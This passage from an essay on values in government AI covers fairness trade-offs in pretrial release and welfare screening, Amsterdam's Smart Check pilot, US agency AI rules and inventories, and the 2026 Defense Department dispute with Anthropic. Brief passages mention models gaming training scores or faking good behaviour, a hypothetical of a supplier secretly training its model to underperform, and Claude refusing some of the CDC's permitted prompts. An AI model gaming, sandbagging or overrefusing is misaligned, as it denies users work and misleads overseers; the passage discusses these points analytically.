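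Their result therefore holds for anyone who accepts the assumptions, but it shows only that a bad case is possible. The Pareto standard also rarely settles the choices that agencies face. A designer can also avoid the bad case by using Chang's idea of letting each claimant waive a guarantee, such as a hearing. That works best when claimants have enough money to refuse the waiver. Someone who has no money for food may accept a small, fast payment and give up a hearing that would have won her much more.

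### What parity cost in pretrial release

Neither theorem shows how much money or accuracy an agency would lose by reducing a gap. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated this for judges deciding whom to detain before trial. They used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County, the source of Chouldechova's data on COMPAS, and trained their own model to predict, without using race, whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years.

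Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a court trying to prevent as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions should detain everyone above a single risk threshold. If the court must also satisfy a parity rule, the best approach is generally a different threshold for each group. The researchers then compared rules that each detained 30 per cent of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data.

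| Rule | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court would detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. To equalise detention rates between Black and White defendants, it would have to detain 51 lower-risk people and release 51 higher-risk people. But under the single threshold, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of White defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of White defendants.

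Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the conflict would usually persist even if two groups had the same base rate, a case that Kleinberg's proof left open. Two groups can have the same average risk, but if one has more people at the extremes, it will have more members above a high threshold.

A single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose 20 per cent of each group would reoffend and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent. A dishonest designer could use prior arrests to give members of one group scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but give everyone in the other group 20 per cent. All the scores would be calibrated, and nobody in the second group would be detained. Applying the same threshold is fair only if the model uses the evidence equally well for both groups.

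These estimates describe the trade-offs at the limit of what the county could achieve by changing only the thresholds. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, the county could also have supervised people in the community or offered them services that make crime less likely. The study's outcome was arrest for violence, so any bias in whom the police arrest also biases the estimates.

### Four programmes where fairness cost almost nothing

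Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reached a very different result in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They examined four programmes that offer help or protection but cannot reach everyone who needs it. Three came from their work with public bodies, and they studied the fourth using public data from an American crowdfunding charity.

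| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail, for mental health outreach | 500 people | White and non-White people |
| San José, California | Serious housing violations | Limited inspections among 4,500 properties | Richer and poorer areas |
| El Salvador | Dropping out of school | 10,000 students | Students of usual age and those old for their grade |
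| DonorsChoose | Classroom appeals that miss their funding goal | 1,000 appeals | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision and fairness by recall, which is one minus the miss rate. In the unadjusted models, recall in Johnson County was about 50 per cent higher for White people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250 per cent.

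To correct the disparities, the team kept the number of places fixed, lowered the threshold for the group with lower recall and raised it for the other until recall was equal. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next period's to avoid overstating how well the method worked. Precision differed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The disparities shrank substantially, though results for small groups were less stable.

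Their explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that when a programme has few places, people just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same risk. Suppose the Kansas programme moved 40 of its 500 places from one group to another, and that 50 per cent of the people who lost a place would have returned to jail, compared with 48 per cent of those who gained one. The programme would then reach, on average, 0.8 fewer people who would have returned to jail. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where an agency selects a bigger share of the population or where the model predicts much better for one group than another.

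That helps to reconcile the two studies, since the Broward County rules detained 30 per cent of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador selected about 3 per cent of students. The studies also measure the loss on different scales. Suppose 700 released defendants would commit 100 violent crimes under the single threshold. A 9 per cent rise is 9 more crimes, and if each involves a different person, precision among the 300 detainees falls by 3 percentage points. That is more than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but the difference is smaller than "9 per cent" and "negligible" suggest. A loss of 3 points may still matter a great deal when the mistakes are violent crimes.

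Agencies may not be able to use the Kansas method everywhere. It sets different thresholds for different groups, so officials must know each person's group and treat people with the same score differently, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Except for a four-month field trial in San José that confirmed the housing model's accuracy, the tests also used past data, and a model may behave differently once an agency uses it.

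### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate, to serve efficiency, equity and rights at once. The city hoped to catch more wrong applications with fewer investigations, treat groups more evenly than its staff did, and spare honest applicants an intrusive check. Dutch officials knew from the childcare benefits affair how badly such a project could go.

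The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, traces the project from its start in 2019. Caseworkers read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from having to repay money they should not have received.

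Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, as well as postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results. It gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

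The training data were weaker than the safeguards. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these worth investigating, whereas in ordinary work they flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion, so the model learned what investigators had found suspicious as well as what was wrong.

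Officials also had to decide what fairness meant. They chose to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
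|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure in the table, as one would expect given that parity measures conflict. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that their mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more.

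To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among cases not worth investigating. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Smart Check now looked better than the existing process on both accuracy and equity. But the correction dealt only with nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

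The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. After meetings that began in autumn 2021, the developers cut the number of variables and removed age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every application was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, when it was almost ready for live use.

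The live pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

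Accounts of the pilot differ on whether a caseworker independently reviewed each application alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that one did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two to see which was more biased.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that showed such bias. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

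### A failed design or the wrong task

People who worked on Smart Check tend to think the design could have improved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Good evidence supports part of his case. A model trained on data in which over half the cases were suspicious will overestimate how many cases are suspicious, and a higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. But a higher threshold alone would not have made the model better at distinguishing sound applications from unsound ones, and Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain why the bias reversed.

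Chance may partly explain the gap between men and women. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women. Women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. A longer pilot could have shown whether the gap was due to chance, but it would have meant investigating more people with a tool that might be unfair to them.

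Opponents think the task was wrong from the beginning. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on what was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. This objection applies less to Smart Check than to a model that predicts reoffending, because an application either contains a serious error or does not when the city scores it. His other objection is harder to answer. A model that treats migrants and women fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, and each further division into subgroups leaves fewer cases for checking this.

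The Participation Council made two arguments in its letter that need separate answers. Its claim that scoring applicants affects their rights does not depend on how well the model works. Its argument from the 3 per cent figure is that the burden on applicants would be out of proportion to the benefit, and a model that spared many honest people an investigation would have weakened that argument. Smart Check failed to do so, and on the evidence of the pilot the council was right that the benefit would not justify the burden.

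After Amsterdam stopped the model, it went back to having caseworkers decide which applicants were suspicious, though its own analysis had found their judgements to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff, then postponed it several times. Its *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished 2024 draft of a letter to councillors, lists safeguards such as having a second person check every decision and not recording applicants' religion or origin. Not recording origin may prevent some prejudice, but it also makes prejudice harder to measure.

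The model did badly on both efficiency and equity, so its failure does not show that the two conflict. It also does not show that every such model must fail. It best supports a modest version of the opponents' view, that a city should ask whether it needs a suspicion score before it spends four years trying to make one fair. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by that model might lead to a needless letter rather than a home visit, so the model could do more good than harm even if it were no more accurate than Smart Check.

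## Values set by elected governments and by AI companies

Amsterdam's city staff chose Smart Check's task, training data and measure of fairness, and elected councillors learned of the project only when it was almost ready for use. A believer in representative government might object that voters elect politicians to choose public aims, which officials then carry out, so government AI should reflect only the elected government's values.

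### The argument from electoral authority

This view is much older than AI. In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, then a young academic, argued that politicians should set the tasks of administration and leave administrators to carry them out in a businesslike way. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Officials have no authority of their own and may act only to carry out the law.
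2. Elections authorise a government's aims, because voters can remove a government whose aims they reject.
3. People who design government AI do the work of officials, and nobody elected them.
4. The law and the government's instructions tell designers what to build.

Designers should therefore give a system the elected government's aims and add none of their own.

Suppose a developer working on the thousand claims quietly decides to count a dollar paid to a claimant as worth three dollars kept by the treasury, which puts disabled claimants first. Many people would welcome the result, but a developer with the opposite sympathies could count the claimant's dollar as worth a third of the treasury's, and voters wouldn't notice either choice. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) warns that private engineers can settle policy questions this way, and argues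 that choices between competing public values must come from democratic processes. Mulligan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because statutes are often vague. If a law requires an agency to pay people what they are due, the agency can comply by looking for overpayments, underpayments or errors of any kind. In the thousand claims, each of these targets selects an entirely different set of households. Legislators also rarely specify whether an agency should act on a 15 per cent risk or a 50 per cent one, so a designer told to add no values still has to choose a threshold.

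Legislators can fill such gaps, but they may take longer than an agency can wait for each threshold. Caputo (2026) recounts an example in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. In 1887 Congress required railway rates to be "reasonable", and the new Interstate Commerce Commission took this as permission to set rates. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1897, and Congress didn't expressly grant the power until 1906.

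A defender of the argument could repair the fourth premise by having designers take such choices to a minister, who publishes the answers. That is practical for the target and the threshold, but not for each of the 800 or so variables in the Allegheny data. It also changes the conclusion that designers can leave values out, because they first have to recognise which technical choices involve values.

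The first premise can accommodate constitutional protection of minorities, because a constitution is law and officials may not violate it, whatever the government wants. Cases are harder when a minority has a serious complaint but no constitutional claim, as often happens when American officials cause a disparity without intending it. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should give special protection to minorities that the majority has shut out of politics, because those groups cannot protect themselves by voting and bargaining.

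Some of the people most affected by control systems cannot vote. The DWP's advances model flagged non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals, and many non-UK nationals cannot vote in parliamentary elections. Almost nobody in immigration detention in the United States can vote in federal elections. Governments may still make rules for people without a vote, as they do for children. But the second premise relies on voters to remove a government that goes too far, which is a weak safeguard for people most voters never meet.

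Aims that change with each government are less of a problem, since elections are meant to let voters change them. But an agency's records change more slowly than its ministers do. If a new government ordered an agency to find underpayments, the agency's model would still have to learn from records made under the old aim.

"The elected government" is also more than one body. When ICE stopped its detention tool from recommending release, the president's officials had changed their aims but Congress had not changed the law. The first premise supports following the law in such a conflict. In practice, American presidents have gained more control over agencies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Caputo thinks the ruling makes it easier for the public to see who is responsible, but it may also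 lead more agencies to change direction after each election.

### Systems aligned with statutory objectives

Caputo suggests that AI could eventually carry out the law more faithfully than people do. Courts and legislators cannot easily check an expert's judgement, so administrative law instead makes agencies keep records, give reasons and answer comments, which is slow. Changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years and required officials to handle 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

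Some of these procedures exist because officials' careers, friendships and political beliefs may lead them away from a statute's purpose. If developers could reliably train an AI system to pursue the statute's objective, and researchers could confirm this by examining the system's internal workings, overseers would need such procedures less. A second AI system could also check every decision instead of a sample. Caputo calls this possibility speculative and distinguishes it from proposals he thinks agencies could adopt with current technology, such as a file documenting each system's purpose, tests and changes.

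He also acknowledges that alignment techniques can fail. A system may learn to score well without doing the task, or may behave well in training just to preserve other goals. He accepts that the plan also fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

Even a perfectly loyal system would need some of the procedures. If it had seen only a claimant's bank records, it could mistake a loan for income, and she would need a hearing to correct the error. Developers also cannot align a system with a vague statutory term such as "reasonable" until somebody decides what it means. Caputo recognises that agencies may hide contested choices behind technology, which he calls "value laundering", and would make them record how they chose their weights and acceptable error rates. The proposal is therefore most convincing for paperwork that monitors officials' motives, and least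 convincing for the notice, reasons and hearing owed to the person affected.

### The instructions to American agencies

The four main sets of instructions that the US government has given its agencies since 2024 show how far an elected government can change the values in its AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages agencies on the president's behalf, wrote three of them, and the other is an executive order.

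| Instruction | Rights | Equity | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 | Safeguards for "rights-impacting" AI, including notice, appeal and, where practicable, a human alternative | Find and reduce significant disparities between groups, and consult affected groups | No separate standard |
| M-25-21, April 2025 | Safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessment, human oversight and appeal | Much lower priority | No separate standard |
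| Executive order, July 2025 | No new safeguards for individuals | "Diversity, equity and inclusion" treated as an ideology to keep out of models' answers | Language models must be truthful and nonpartisan |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | A way for users to report unsuitable answers | No new duty | Contract terms and supplier documents to enforce the order |

The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 separated AI that affects rights from AI that affects safety. The Trump administration's M-25-21 merged the two into one high-impact class. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, were struck by how much of the first memorandum the second kept. Both cover roughly the same systems, including those that control access to benefits, and both require agencies to stop using AI that does not meet the minimum safeguards. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum,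 so she has some interest in finding that it lasted, but the overlap is plain from the texts.

The main losses were in equity protections and notices to individuals, which Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, identify as the two areas where the administrations disagree. The loss of notice may matter more than it seems, because people who do not know that AI influenced a decision are unlikely to contest its role.

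This change was legitimate under the argument from electoral authority, because a new government had different priorities and published them. The continuity also suggests that more than one party supports testing, monitoring and appeals.

Under President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope and America's founders. In a December memorandum, OMB told agencies to put the principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as usage policies and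 model descriptions. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

The order covers only language models, not the predictive models agencies use to choose whom to audit or investigate. An agency could buy a nonpartisan chatbot and still use a fraud model that flags one group far more often than another.

### Whether neutrality is attainable

Supporters of the neutrality standard can point to failures that almost anyone would recognise, such as a government model inventing historical facts or helping one party's supporters more readily than another's. Developers can test for the second failure by giving a model the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only the name of the party. If it refuses 40 requests about one party but 10 about the other, they can investigate the difference and reduce it without deciding which party is right.

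Public servants have political opinions, but the public already expects them to serve every applicant alike. It is not strange for a government to require its software to do the same.

Many choices have no neutral option, even when none of the options is partisan. The benefit agency could instruct its assistant to settle enquiries quickly, which saves the treasury money, or to check for unclaimed benefits, which helps claimants. If the agency leaves the matter to the developer's default settings, the developer makes the choice.

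The order's account of ideology is also contested. It lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion. If an official asks a model why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, a truthful answer would describe how the choice of target produced the gap. Nothing in the order forbids that answer, and the order's defenders could say that reporting a finding doesn't count as dogma. But a supplier that could lose a contract may prefer a vaguer answer, especially when the administration that wrote the rule also judges compliance.

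Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can still approximate neutrality and should try. That seems right for treating political sides evenly, which developers can measure. But the aim of neutrality gives an agency little guidance on whom to investigate, how much error to accept or what to tell a claimant. For those choices, the agency does better to state its values than to claim it has none.

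### What agencies reported

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, so the public can partly see how they have applied these instructions. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared three years of entries, which rose from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. They also searched for words linked to particular values in 2,821 of the 2025 inventory's answers about expected benefits.

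| Benefit mentioned | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1,260 | 44.7% |
| Accuracy or consistency | 424 | 15.0% |
| Safety or security | 173 | 6.1% |
| Access to services | 160 | 5.7% |
| Equity or fairness | 13 | 0.5% |

The search words for efficiency were mostly about staff time, workload and cost, so they usually picked up savings for the agency. The low figure for equity is hard to interpret, because an agency may want to reach neglected groups without using the word, and equity has little to do with some entries, such as a system for detecting invasive bullfrogs. The search also covered only one year, so it cannot show that the change of government caused the low figure.

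The evidence on classification is more worrying. Das and colleagues matched 272 AI uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with their entries for 2025. Of these, 228 became "high-impact" and 44 did not. Uses classed in 2024 as affecting only rights fell outside the new class more often (24 of 102) than those classed as affecting both rights and safety (14 of 153).

Some of the 44 may have been misclassified before, and 13 other uses moved into the high-impact class after agencies had said they affected neither rights nor safety. But agencies rarely explained their decisions. They moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no justification, and gave none for 18. Agencies had to give reasons for using the intermediate category, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", but the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries.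 The department's Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, while its Bureau of Prisons did not.

Once an AI use loses its high-impact classification, the agency no longer has to report an impact assessment, monitoring or an appeal process for it. The 2025 form also dropped questions from 2024 about disparities between groups, notice to the people affected and the option of a human alternative. The 2024 entry for Hurricane Score, an immigration enforcement tool, named false positives and bias as risks and described a way to contest the outcome. The 2025 entry left out bias and said the law ruled out an appeal, without explaining the change. The Department of Homeland Security retired the tool in a July 2026 update.

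Agencies write these inventories themselves, and a blank answer does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, left many answers blank and completed most of them after an April 2026 deadline. Still, the gaps weaken the case for leaving values to elected governments. An administration may give equity a lower priority, but voters can judge that decision only if they can find out how it affects people.

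### Values inside general-purpose models

Agencies also use models whose values a company set before the government bought them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow human values and intentions. In the ordinary commercial version, other software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that limits what they may do with the model.

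Customers can read a usage policy, but training may affect a model's behavior in ways that neither they nor the developer expected. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because of limits that Anthropic had designed for the general public. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice or negligence.

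Usage policies can also protect the people agencies make decisions about. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in essential government services, migration and law enforcement without human review. Such a term would prohibit an agency from using the company's models as Michigan used MiDAS, to make fraud findings with no staff involved.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

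A conflict over usage limits reached the courts in 2026. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used the model.

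In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

Anthropic's technical reasons were that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On law and values, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

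Hegseth's main reason was that he wanted the department to keep control. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the government to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

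Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said a few uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 6 March the department told staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

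Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no reasonable basis for the label. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also noted that the department had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security just before calling it a danger. She did not order the department to buy Claude, and both sides agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers.

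The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the department's decision while the case continued. At a May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

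The rulings concern different statutes, so neither cancels the other, but the judges disagree about how reasonable the department's fear was. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Under the September ruling, the department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defence work.

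### Whether a company may refuse a lawful use

The argument from electoral authority applies to officials and to people doing officials' work. A company still negotiating a contract is in neither group, and it can normally decline to sell. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop states from using them in lawful executions. The states could still carry out executions if they found another means.

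In defence, a government has good reason to insist on clear terms or choose another supplier, because phrases such as "mass surveillance" are open to interpretation and commanders do not want to argue with a supplier about a contract in the middle of an operation. These concerns do not justify punishing Anthropic across the rest of the economy, which Lin found the government had tried to do. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

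Anthropic's two kinds of reason also deserve different weight. A developer has tested its product and is well placed to warn that the product is not reliable enough for a task, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. If the law has fallen behind the technology, Congress is the proper body to change it, and a company's limit is at best a stopgap while legislators decide.

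How the company refuses also matters. Anthropic stated its limits in the contract, and the department knew about them when it bought the product. It would be much worse for a company to accept "all lawful uses" and then secretly train its model to perform badly at some of them, because it would be overriding the government's choice without the government knowing. The Washington judges had this danger in mind. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the department had given the company a high-level security clearance after 18 months of vetting. The majority could reply that a company with declared objections has a motive that other suppliers lack. But any developer might have undeclared objections, so the government also has reason to test every supplier's model.

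### Dependence on a company's values

A supplier's refusal leaves the final decision with the government only if the government can use another supplier. Hegseth said he could, which makes it hard to describe Anthropic's limits as a veto. An agency that has built its work around one model is in a weaker position, because it may have to accept the supplier's changes to the model or its terms.

Dependence of this kind may already be common in office work. In the 2025 inventories, 86.7 per cent of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports, up from 39.0 per cent a year earlier, though a change in the form probably explains part of the rise. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about what data they gave it or who checked its output. If a model's summaries tend to omit a claimant's account of why her income changed, officials in several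 agencies could make the same mistake in their decisions without anyone having chosen it.

Letting a company set the values of public-sector AI is a democratic problem even when those values are good. Voters cannot remove a company's managers, and an agency may be unable to find out what values the model learned in training. Caputo recommends contracts that let agencies audit a model and switch suppliers, and suggests that governments build their own models where rights and welfare are most at stake. Mulligan and Bamberger advise designers to preserve flexibility where possible instead of fixing values in the technology. Both approaches would make it easier for a newly elected government to change the values its AI systems follow.

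But giving the government more control does not necessarily protect the people its systems affect. If a welfare agency insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses" and the law did not require a person to review each decision, the agency would remove a safeguard that the supplier's terms might have provided. Claimants could not rely on those terms anyway, because the company can change them and claimants are not parties to the contract.

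## Values of the public and of the people affected

People who want the public to have more influence over government AI hold three views. Some think a system should pursue what most people prefer. Others think the people it makes or shapes decisions about should have extra say. Elections don't give them this, since benefit claimants, for example, get no more say over a benefit system than anyone else. A third group thinks a system should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept.

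Suppose an agency could use AI to decide claims two weeks sooner, but would wrongly refuse more people. Supporters of the majority view would ask the whole public whether the faster decisions justify the extra wrongful refusals. Supporters of the affected-party view would give claimants' answers more weight. Supporters of the shared-principle view would ask whether everyone could accept the rule, including the people wrongly refused.

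### The majority view

Taxpayers fund public services, and nearly anyone could need a benefit one day. A majority vote gives each person's judgement the same weight and usually leaves more people living under rules they chose than a smaller group's decision would. Asking people directly about AI also provides information that elections don't. A vote for a party covers tax, defence and hundreds of other matters, so an agency can't infer from it how many wrongful refusals the voter would accept.

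*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, 2021) reports an early experiment on which failures of government AI the public minds most. In June 2019, 1,460 American adults each read a short description of a government algorithm. About half read about a tool that judges a child's risk of abuse, inspired by the one in Allegheny County, and the rest read about a tool that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Some descriptions added that the tool was biased, that officials could not tell how it reached its results, or that people lost human contact. Participants then gave ratings on scales from −10 to 10. The table shows how much each failure lowered the average rating.

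| Failure described | Feelings about the tool | Trust in its decisions | Quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human response | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

All the figures except the last two in the bottom row are statistically significant by the usual standard. Liberals and conservatives ranked the failures in the same order, though conservatives liked the tools more overall. The researchers had expected people to worry more about children than about defendants, but found no significant difference.

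The agreement between liberals and conservatives supports the majority view, because it suggests that the public shares some values about AI. The order is less certain, because each person read about one failure at most, and a milder description of bias or a harsher one of secrecy could have changed it. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans. The experiment also assumed that AI would be used, so it does not show whether people would rather have an official decide.

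In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom each read about tax, welfare and bail decisions, made either by officials or with the help of AI. When the description mentioned only AI's benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials made the decisions. But people's feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

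Some descriptions added one of three risks: government might become unable to manage without AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody might understand how it made them. With any of these, the feeling of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

An agency could therefore get a majority for or against AI by choosing what its survey mentions. The comparison also put AI at some disadvantage, because no version described the risks of relying on officials, who can be slow or prejudiced.

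People's opinions of government AI may partly reflect their opinions of the government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. In a Belgian experiment, general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's views. If an agency used polls to set its thresholds, the number of wrongful refusals it tolerated might change whenever ministers became less popular.

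### The affected-party view

Most people who answer a survey about wrongful refusals will never be wrongly refused themselves. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that the people who might be wrongly refused should have a say, even where it would not improve the results. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people dominate others when they can set the conditions under which those others act without giving them any such power in return.

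Fraud systems often fit this description. Officials decide what a claimant must prove and how quickly, and they may choose the system's design without asking any elected body. Claimants have almost no influence over these officials. On Young's account, letting claimants help choose the system's aims and rules is part of treating them as equals. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, similarly propose that individuals and communities should have a right to take part in developing and governing the AI that shapes their lives.

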